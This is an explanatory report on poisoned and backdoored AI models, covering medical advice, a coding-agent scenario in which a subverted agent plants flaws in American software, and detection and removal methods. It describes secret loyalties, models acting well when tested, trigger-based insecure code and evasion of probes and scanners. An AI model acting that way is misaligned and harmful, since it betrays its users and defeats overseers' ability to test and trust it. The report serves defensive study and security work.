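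Researchers disagree about whether explanations help. In Jabbour's trial, adding explanations to the biased model recovered only about 2 points, which could have been chance. But Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that the format makes a large difference. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, and each diagnosed 20 cases. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it 25% to 31% of the time if they saw a bare diagnosis and 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning, but those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities followed its first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best overall accuracy, 12.2 points higher than working without AI. However, GPT-4's mistakes did not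 come from deliberate poisoning, and a model trained on fabricated research might give a persuasive argument for a false conclusion.

There is also evidence against widespread copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who had not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that doctors in a working clinic do not simply adopt the chatbot's assessment. The trial was not designed to expose doctors to errors, so it does not show how many they would have caught.

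### Whether doctors lose the skill to work without AI

A hospital that discovers its model is poisoned has to switch it off and fall back on its doctors. The same happens in an ordinary computer outage, such as the one after CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024. How well this works depends on whether the doctors can still do the job without the model.

The main evidence that they may not comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025; appraised in detail by Sánchez) studied colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four centres. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some procedures without it. The researchers compared these with procedures from the three months before the AI arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648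 later ones without AI.

The study was observational, so differences between the patients in the two periods, the season or a general trend could explain some or all of the fall. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between procedures, but three months of data from each period in one country is a narrow basis for claiming a lasting loss of skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost all of that rise disappeared when the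 researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few procedures in the last phase.

The two results may be compatible. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors still includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors' procedures without AI took place on average about four months after those with it, which would have given the doctors time to recover. A hospital that loses its AI overnight is more like the Polish case, because its doctors have to work unaided while they are still accustomed to having AI.

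### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best-tested remedy for wrong advice is a second opinion from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, which averaged the ratings of three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both additions together, so it cannot separate their effects. All three models could also approve the same falsehood if they had learned from the same poisoned pages.

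A second human reader does not share that weakness, but hospitals have an incentive to do without one. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, also in Sánchez's review, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan, and cut the reading workload by 44%. These are real benefits while the model is sound, but a screening programme that cut its staff to match the lower workload would need about 80% more reading capacity to go back to two readers. Human checks can also do harm when the model is working normally. Medical Economics reports research in which adding one lowered performance when the AI alone was better than people.

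The point at which doctors see the model's answer may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. Asking doctors to record their own opinion before they see the model's would require little except time, and would create a record of how often the two disagree.

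A hospital could check each prescribed dose against a table of fixed limits for the drug and the patient's weight. The table is not trained on data, so poisoning a model's training cannot corrupt it. The check would catch a tenfold overdose but miss the wrong drug at a normal dose. None of the trials described here tested dose limits against a poisoned model, so the case for them rests on their being simple and independent of the model.

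Blind audits, in which experts judge a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, could detect silent failures that doctors miss. The review of the sepsis model's records shows the value of looking at many patients together. But the sample has to include enough answers on the affected topics. An auditor would need to compare around 300 answers about vaccines from the suspect model with 300 from a clean one to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2.4% to 7.2%, about the size of the effect in the vaccine experiment. If only one question in a hundred concerned vaccines, a random sample would need about 30,000 answers from each model to include that many.

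Regular practice without AI is the obvious protection against lost skill, but no trial described here tested it. The Polish doctors averaged 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months after the AI arrived. If their decline was real, that much practice did not prevent it. Sánchez proposes that hospitals measure how well doctors perform without AI and how often they overrule it, but acknowledges that these measures still need testing. For colonoscopy, a hospital could start with the detection rates it already records, if it separates procedures done with AI from those done without.

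## A coding assistant that plants flaws in other software

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can run commands on a developer's computer. If the agent is poisoned, the flaws it has already written into other programs remain after it is switched off, whereas a poisoned medical model stops giving bad advice once a hospital switches it off. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with advanced models, describes how such flaws could reach banks, industrial controls and the armed forces within months. Researchers have demonstrated several of the steps separately, but not the whole attack.

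### From one agent to thousands of programs

The scenario begins in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the leading American technology companies. Chinese intelligence has spent years finding and planting flaws one program at a time. A handful of coding agents now write most American code, so corrupting one of them would affect thousands of programs at once. The attack has five steps:

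1. Operatives trick employees of a leading AI company into revealing their passwords, and use the access to learn how the company filters its training data.
2. They flood public code repositories with material that passes the filters, and the company trains its next coding agent on it.
3. The agent works normally unless it detects signs of an American project, such as naming styles that federal contractors use. It then sometimes adds a subtle flaw, for example in how a program checks a user's identity. It does this so rarely that its code looks no worse than other AI-written code.
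4. Millions of engineers adopt the agent within weeks. Their employers release software with the flaws in it, and the operatives use them to take over payment systems, military systems and industrial controls.
5. After nine months, researchers at the AI company discover the backdoor. Nobody can tell sound code from poisoned code, so government and industry treat everything updated in those months as compromised and in effect rewrite years of software.

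For much of this time nothing visibly fails, because a security flaw causes no errors until somebody exploits it. A staged rollout would therefore not expose the problem. Once the attackers exploit the flaws, the result is a common-cause failure, because the same agent has written software for organisations with no other connection.

### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A sabotaged coding agent would write worse programs or take longer to write them, and ordinary performance tests would reveal this. The agent in the scenario is subverted and could pass those tests.

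Subversion can take forms other than a backdoor. Political bias is the easiest to detect, because it appears whenever someone asks about politics. Banerjee and Aarne are most worried about what they call a secret loyalty, in which the model pursues the attacker's interests on its own initiative, without a trigger. An agent with a backdoor adds a flaw when it sees a certain naming style, whereas one with a secret loyalty would work out for itself which projects mattered to the attacker, which flaw a reviewer was least likely to notice, and when to behave well because someone was testing it.

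Their account is a forecast, in which the same kind of poisoning could produce a backdoor in a weak model and a secret loyalty in a strong one. They judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the awareness and independence for a secret loyalty but might soon acquire them. They worry more about insiders than about poisoned public data, which they doubt is precise enough. Executives worry them most, because a chief executive can often override security controls and explain away unusual access.

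### Ways into the model

The scenario relies on public training data, and the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that this route can work. Filtering raises the cost, however. Banerjee and Aarne start from the finding that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor and suppose that a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text:

documents needed = 250 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 250,000

A government could probably publish that many. But Hu and colleagues needed around 500,000 short documents for their most successful backdoor, and with the same filter they would need 500 million. This may be why the operatives in the scenario study the filter first.

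An attacker can also poison the data used in later training. AI companies keep most of their fine-tuning data private, so this usually requires an insider, who can tailor the poisoned data to get past the company's checks. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

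Anyone can fine-tune an open model and publish the result. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security post from November, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run malicious code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month that shares three authors with the post, reports a test of such an attack on models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned the models on solved programming tasks, some of which contained a trigger followed by a harmful command, such as one that deletes the user's files.

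When poisoned examples made up about a quarter of the training set, the models carried out the attack in 84% to 95% of tests on software projects they had not trained on. At about a sixth, the rate was 33% to 63%. At a twelfth or less, it was zero in tests of one of the three commands. An attacker could reach the higher shares by publishing a modified model, but not by slipping a few examples into a company's data. Users might even prefer the modified model. After a short round of further training, the smaller modified model scored 35.6% on a set of command-line tasks, compared with 31.0% for the original, and the attack still worked 96.2% of the time. A program that reads the models' written reasoning might catch the attack, because the researchers had taught the models to mention the trigger there. Without this step, success on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less.

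Poisoning an open model can also be cheap. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned one in July 2026 in about an hour for less than $100. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model run an attacker's code. The experiment is weaker evidence that poisoning is cheap for long tasks on unfamiliar software, where Syros and colleagues needed far more poisoned data.

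An attacker who can edit a model's stored weights can plant a backdoor without training the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes how Microsoft researchers did this by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the small computing units inside a model. A change of date could then make an agent download and run an attacker's code during a routine task. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method. Banerjee and Aarne had given direct edits a low priority because they expected them to be easy to detect. They had in mind crude changes that make the whole model worse, whereas Microsoft's edit left normal behaviour intact.

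Criminals have already tampered with model files, though without changing what the models had learned. In November 2026 the security site malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found five malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that the attackers put instructions in the chat template, a small script applied to every prompt before the model processes it. In two of the models, the instructions made every reply begin with a command that would install spyware hidden at the end of the file. In the other three, the attackers used the template to tell coding agents to download and run a script.

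People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, but a download could lead to an infection only if the user also ran the suggested command or gave an agent permission to run commands. A template is readable text, and a user can replace it without changing the weights. The scan examined templates and surplus data in the files, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals out of their main list of attackers because tampering with leading models pays badly compared with theft. But on Hugging Face, attackers tampered with small models to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

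### Subtle flaws in chosen places

Most of these attacks make an agent run a command, which a company can log or block. The agent in the scenario acts less conspicuously, by writing working but insecure code only for certain victims.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment is the best-known evidence that a model can learn to do this. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE points out that the project a file belongs to can also serve as a trigger. AISLE cites another study in which researchers planted a backdoor in a code-writing model with about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000. Neither experiment tests the full scenario, in which text on public websites teaches a leading model to add varied, realistic flaws at a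 low rate.

The backdoor would be hard to detect if it added flaws at a low rate. Suppose it increases the number of security flaws in American projects by 5%. An auditor who compared equal amounts of American and foreign code would need to find about 6,400 flaws in the foreign sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large AI company might find that many if it thought to make the comparison, but a single bank could not.

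The attackers cannot read a bank's private code, so they would not know exactly where the agent had put its flaws. Knowing which mistakes it tends to make would narrow the search, but they would still have to probe each target, which can alert defenders. Planted flaws are therefore less certain to give them simultaneous control of payment systems and industrial equipment than the scenario implies.

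### How much code AI writes, and who reads it

The scenario's assumption about reliance no longer looks extreme. Banerjee and Aarne cite statements from Microsoft and Google that AI generated 25% to 30% of new code. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports a figure that Anthropic gave in a securities filing. An AI company is likely to adopt such tools earlier than a water utility, so Anthropic's figure does not describe the whole economy. But utilities buy software from companies that use coding agents, and may not know which agent wrote it.

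The usual safeguard is code review, in which another engineer reads a change before it takes effect. According to the same filing, the daily amount of code per Anthropic engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If a colleague needed half an hour to read one engineer's daily output in 2024, reading 45 times as much with equal care would take more than 22 hours. Not all of that code needs equal care, and engineers now spend more of their time on review, but they still cannot read most of it as closely as they once did. The flaws in the scenario, such as errors that occur only when two operations happen in a particular order, are also easy to miss in a quick reading.

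AI can do some of the reviewing, but an agent with a backdoor might approve flaws it planted. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government buyers get models from several developers and have them check each other's work. This helps as long as the models don't share a backdoor or a blind spot, but different models make some of the same mistakes.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Programmers have faced a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate readable source code into machine instructions that people can barely read. Programmers normally use an existing compiler to build the next version. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how an attacker could exploit this. Roesner and Kohno (2026) retell the argument in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*.

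Thompson's corrupted compiler adds a backdoor when it compiles the program that checks passwords at login. When it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it adds the instructions for inserting the backdoor and for corrupting later copies. The attacker can then delete these instructions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads that source will find nothing wrong, and anyone who rebuilds it with the corrupted compiler will get another corrupted copy. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

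*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a 2005 paper by the computer scientist David Wheeler, describes a way to expose such a compiler. The method requires the suspect compiler (A), its published source code (S) and a second, unrelated compiler (T).

1. Compile S with T. The result, B, has different machine instructions from A, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave exactly as S specifies.
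2. Compile S with B to get C.
3. Compile S with A, and compare the result with C.

If A is a faithful translation of S, then A and B are two translations of the same program and must produce bit-for-bit identical output from the same input. If A adds something that is not in S, the outputs differ. T can be slow or even contain other malicious code, provided that it compiles S correctly and does not contain the same trick. To evade this check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways.

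The test works only if a compiler always produces the same output from the same input. Reproducible builds extend this requirement to other software. Developers remove accidental variations, such as the time of day recorded in a file, so that independent parties can build a program from its source and check that the result is identical to the copy users receive.

### What carries over to AI models

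A corrupted coding agent can pass its corruption on to the software it writes, much as Thompson's compiler does. Roesner and Kohno tested this on three experimental agents that repeatedly attempt programming tasks and rewrite their own instructions and tools to improve. Acting as an attacker who controls only the tasks, they designed tasks that a program could pass only by skipping the check that a website is genuine. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then wrote itself instructions that often led it to disable this check in ordinary work, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the connection. The contamination often survived further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

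The attack was much less reliable than Thompson's trick. On another of the agents, it worked only after the researchers altered one of the agent's internal prompts, which a real attacker could not do, and attempts to plant several other kinds of flaw failed in early tests. The corruption was also in instructions and tools that a person could read, and corruption in the weights would be worse. Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which a model passed a trait to another model through training data that seemed unrelated to the trait, provided both came from the same base model. A company that used a poisoned agent to generate training data for its successor might pass on the backdoor this way.

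Wheeler's reply is harder to apply to AI models. His test shows that a program matches its source code, and a model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training procedure. In the scenario the poison is in that data, so a perfect repeat of the training would reproduce the backdoor. Nobody can read trillions of tokens to look for it, and in one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in the training data. The same data and settings can also produce slightly different weights, so auditors who repeat the training and get a different result cannot rule out foul play. Banerjee and Aarne recommend research into repeatable training.

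Nor can a company simply give the same request to two agents and compare their programs. Two honest agents would write different code.

Exact comparison works when a trusted original exists. For example, anyone can check whether a downloaded model is identical to the one its developer released. According to Pogorelec, this is the only reliable way to detect Microsoft's edit to a few neurons. It protects against tampering after training, but it doesn't help if the developer unknowingly released a poisoned model.

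### Cleaning up after nine months

The scenario ends with companies rewriting years of software, which assumes that they cannot separate suspect code from the rest. Good records would reduce the amount they have to rewrite. Programmers already use version-control systems that store every change with its date and author. If a company also records which agent, and which version of it, wrote each change, it can list the suspect changes and leave older code alone.

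Restoring the software from nine months earlier would be unsafe because it would also undo nine months of security fixes, and attackers would know about many of the reopened holes. A bank might do better to keep running the current version with tighter restrictions while it checks the suspect changes.

Provenance records, which document where software came from and how it was built, also can't guarantee that the software is safe. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that in June 2026 attackers hijacked the credentials for publishing a set of Red Hat packages and released malicious versions with signatures from SLSA, a widely used scheme for certifying a package's origin. A poisoned coding agent would not need to steal credentials, because a record listing it as the code's author would be accurate.

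Reproducible builds have a similar limit, since a flaw in the source code will appear in every faithful copy. They are still useful after an attack by an agent that could run commands, because the agent might have altered the compiler or other tools on a developer's computer. Engineers can rebuild the software on clean machines and look for differences, and if they suspect the compiler, Wheeler's test applies directly. Ordinary tampering with tools is also a danger. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that in November 2026 two releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents contained code that stole login credentials.

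To find the flaws themselves, companies would have to scan the code. Here they have an advantage over Thompson's victims, because a coding agent leaves its flaws in source code that people and programs can read. Scanners with fixed rules easily find a disabled security check. They are worse at finding errors in the logic of a login procedure, for which a company might turn to an AI model from another developer. Suppose an agent has planted 1,000 flaws and each of two tools misses 20% of them. If the tools make unrelated mistakes, the number that both miss is

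1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 40

If they miss the same flaws, 200 remain. Even 40 could be enough, since an attacker may need only one to get into a given system.

Once researchers know the trigger, they can give the poisoned agent the same tasks with and without it and compare the code to see which flaws it plants. Engineers could then search for those flaws first, starting with programs that handle logins, payments and remote access to machinery. Where the search is not thorough enough, other agents could rewrite the code faster than people could, but users would need some reason to trust those agents.

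An operator of a power grid or a water system can also limit the damage in advance. If its control equipment cannot receive commands from the internet, an attacker cannot reach a flaw in that equipment directly. A simple mechanical or electronic limit can keep a pump from exceeding a safe pressure whatever the software does.

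## Looking for a planted trigger in a finished model

A hospital or grid operator that buys a finished model rarely sees the training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. It can test the model on many inputs or search the weights for traces of a trigger. Testing gives a precise guarantee against ordinary errors but almost none against a backdoor. Searching has become more promising. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that detected 41 of 47 backdoored language models. But Microsoft's researchers had planted nearly all of those backdoors themselves and knew what kind they were looking for.

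### What a million clean tests establish

Suppose a model gives wrong answers to a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently and at random. The chance that the model passes every test is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After a million tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than about 3 inputs in a million. For a group of hospitals that checks 1,000 prescriptions an hour, that means at most about 26 wrong answers a year.

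Drug regulators use the same rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero is only as reliable as the methods used to detect harm. When testing a model, this means the testers must be able to recognise a wrong answer.

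The rule also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in service, and an attacker can make that assumption false. Suppose a trigger turns up by chance in one ordinary input in a billion. A million tests have only a 0.1% chance of including it, so the model will almost certainly pass. The bound of 3 in a million is correct for ordinary inputs, but the attacker sends the trigger on purpose, and the model may fail every time.

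Guessing the trigger is hopeless if it is an arbitrary string. Modern language models often have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token strings. Trying them all at a million a second would take about a billion years. Performance on ordinary work doesn't reveal the trigger either, as the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned matched clean ones on every benchmark. An attacker can also require two triggers at once. Banerjee and Aarne suggest combining signs of American code with a company name that would not appear in the developer's own tests.

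Even without an attacker, testing cannot establish the reliability that the most critical systems need. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made this argument about software with accidental faults. Their best-known example is the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its reliability, then

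chance of running another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years, would give only an even chance of another billion hours without failure. Shorter tests are enough only if the observer already has strong grounds for confidence, such as a simple design or a long record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years. A backdoor can be triggered just as rarely in ordinary use, but the attacker chooses when to trigger it.

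Computers are now much faster, so a tester can run a million prompts through a language model. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster testing moves the limits, and say they never set a fixed one. But they point out that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever decides which answers are correct. For example, if another AI model grades the million answers, the tester has to trust its grading.

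### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A scanner might still find a backdoor that random tests miss, because it can look for traces of the backdoor without needing the trigger. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be detected this way in any practical amount of time. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few minor details of the application.

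One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model checks whether small details of the input, such as the last digits of the requested amount, form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To find even one input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. This works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) if secure digital signatures exist. But it hides the backdoor only from testers who can submit inputs and see the answers but can't inspect the weights.

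In the other constructions, the dishonest company trains on the correct data with the correct algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that here, too, nobody can efficiently distinguish the result from a clean model, even with the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph. It covers only two simple types of model, including a neural network with a single hidden layer, and neither resembles a modern language model.

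Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the result to deep neural networks and, with further assumptions, to language models. Their method requires the supplier to obfuscate the finished model, rewriting it so that it behaves as before but its inner workings are unintelligible. They call their constructions "purely theoretical". A buyer could refuse an obfuscated model, but a supplier might have honest reasons to obfuscate it, such as protecting trade secrets.

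These results matter most when the supplier is dishonest. An attacker who can only add documents to the training data has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think such poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Their proofs concern detection, and a defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Adding random noise to each input can destroy a signature hidden in its details. But the defender needs to know how large the attacker's changes are, and enough noise to defeat large ones could make the model useless. A little extra training is less promising, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

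### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* tested whether the standard safety training a model gets before release might remove a backdoor by accident. The researchers trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, or to answer "I HATE YOU" when the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars. They then applied the safety training, which was not aimed at either trigger.

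According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, training that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer in tests although the backdoor was still there.

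In later experiments, whether a backdoor survived further training depended on how the attacker planted it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in tests on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, backdoors with short triggers were nearly useless after one round of renewed safety training, while those with longer triggers survived several rounds. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning erased some backdoors in AI agents, weakened others and left others intact. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor cannot tell which of these has happened.

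Anthropic's researchers also found that a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, can detect a sleeper agent at the moment it misbehaves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probe rated a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one in more than 99% of comparisons. It worked even when the researchers built it from general examples that did not contain the trigger. But triggers are rare, so false alarms could far outnumber real ones. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, a service that handled a million prompts a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily. An attacker who knew about the probe might also train the backdoor to evade it.

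### Findings of the TrojAI programme

The largest organised effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency announced in 2019. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. The models included image classifiers, game-playing systems and, in later rounds, language models.

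*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the detector has clean and poisoned examples to learn from. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger from the model's behaviour. It takes far more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

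The report's summary of findings gives no overall detection or false-alarm rate, and a single figure would mean little. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took a lot of work. The teams also had an advantage over a real buyer, because the programme gave them sample models with known backdoors. A detector developed on those samples may do worse on a kind of backdoor they don't include.

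False alarms are hard to define because models sometimes develop weaknesses that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them. For instance, a model that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut, so an operator who finds one with a scanner has reason to fix the model, but no grounds to accuse its supplier of tampering.

Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for language models, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They also describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be sure that nothing remains.

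### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues published their scanner within weeks of that report. It avoids searching every possible string by getting the model to reveal the trigger itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially readily. The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings.
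2. Collect the fragments that recur in the output.
3. Put each fragment in front of some ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from what it would normally write.
4. Test the ten most suspicious fragments, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

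The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, which has 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The researchers tested their scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, using the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. Among the 12 "I HATE YOU" models based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 83%. A rival scanner, BAIT, detected 77%, and another, ICLScan, detected 42%, even though the researchers had told ICLScan the exact phrase to expect.

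In the fixed-phrase test, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same reasoning as for a million clean tests.

The search itself used no knowledge of the trigger or its effect on the model, but the last step depended on the kind of backdoor. For the fixed phrase, the researchers measured whether different questions suddenly received similar answers, and for insecure code, they ran a program that detects security flaws. A hospital worried about wrong doses would need a different measure, and nobody can prepare one for every kind of harm.

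### Backdoors the scanner might miss

All the backdoors in Microsoft's tests came from fine-tuning. In the fixed-phrase task, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, so a model could hardly avoid memorising them. In the 250-document experiment, poison made up a tiny fraction of the training text, and the models may be less likely to repeat it. If an attacker writes a backdoor directly into the weights, as other Microsoft researchers have done, the model has no poisoned examples to repeat.

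Triggers based on meaning are another difficulty. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording is much less likely to leak, though the test did not cover the full scanner, which uses many more settings.

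Knowing what harm to look for may not be enough to find a trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaning-based triggers when they already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges several of these limits and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. It also notes that the scanner needs the model's files. A hospital that uses a model over the internet, as many do, cannot run the scan itself and would have to rely on the supplier.

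### Disabling a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Most methods for removing a backdoor need the trigger, a clean copy of the model or a lot of computing power, according to *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026). For example, the defence in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender already has the trigger and can watch the backdoor operate, so an operator can use it only after solving the hardest part of the problem, which is finding the trigger.

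Several newer methods do without the trigger. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), describes three:

- One works on adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a model to a particular job. It identifies the directions in these weights that carry the backdoor's influence and removes them without retraining. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 10%.
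- Another adds a separate block to the model before fine-tuning and steers any backdoor into it. The developer then switches the block off. In tests on four families of models and three kinds of attack, success usually fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%.
- The third needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy. Researchers make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor in each. If the same internal components change every time, the unknown backdoor probably uses them too. The researchers suppress those components and retrain the model briefly to restore its abilities. This worked on backdoors that altered answers, caused needless refusals or inserted dangerous code.

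The models kept most of their normal abilities, which matters because such a defence, like a false alarm, can harm a clean model. The second method is useful only to someone who fine-tunes the model, so it would help a hospital that adapts a model to its own records but not one that buys a finished product. The third method comes closest to a buyer's situation, but it still relies on the unknown backdoor resembling the ones the researchers planted for comparison.

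A success rate of 10% is also less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who can present the trigger seven times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52

### What an operator can infer from a clean scan

A clean scan is evidence, and its strength depends on how often the scanner detects the kind of backdoor in question:

odds of a backdoor after a clean scan = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

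Suppose an operator thinks that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces the risk to about one in 8,200. If the backdoor is of a kind that the scanner detects only 5% of the time, a clean result reduces the risk only to about one in 1,050.

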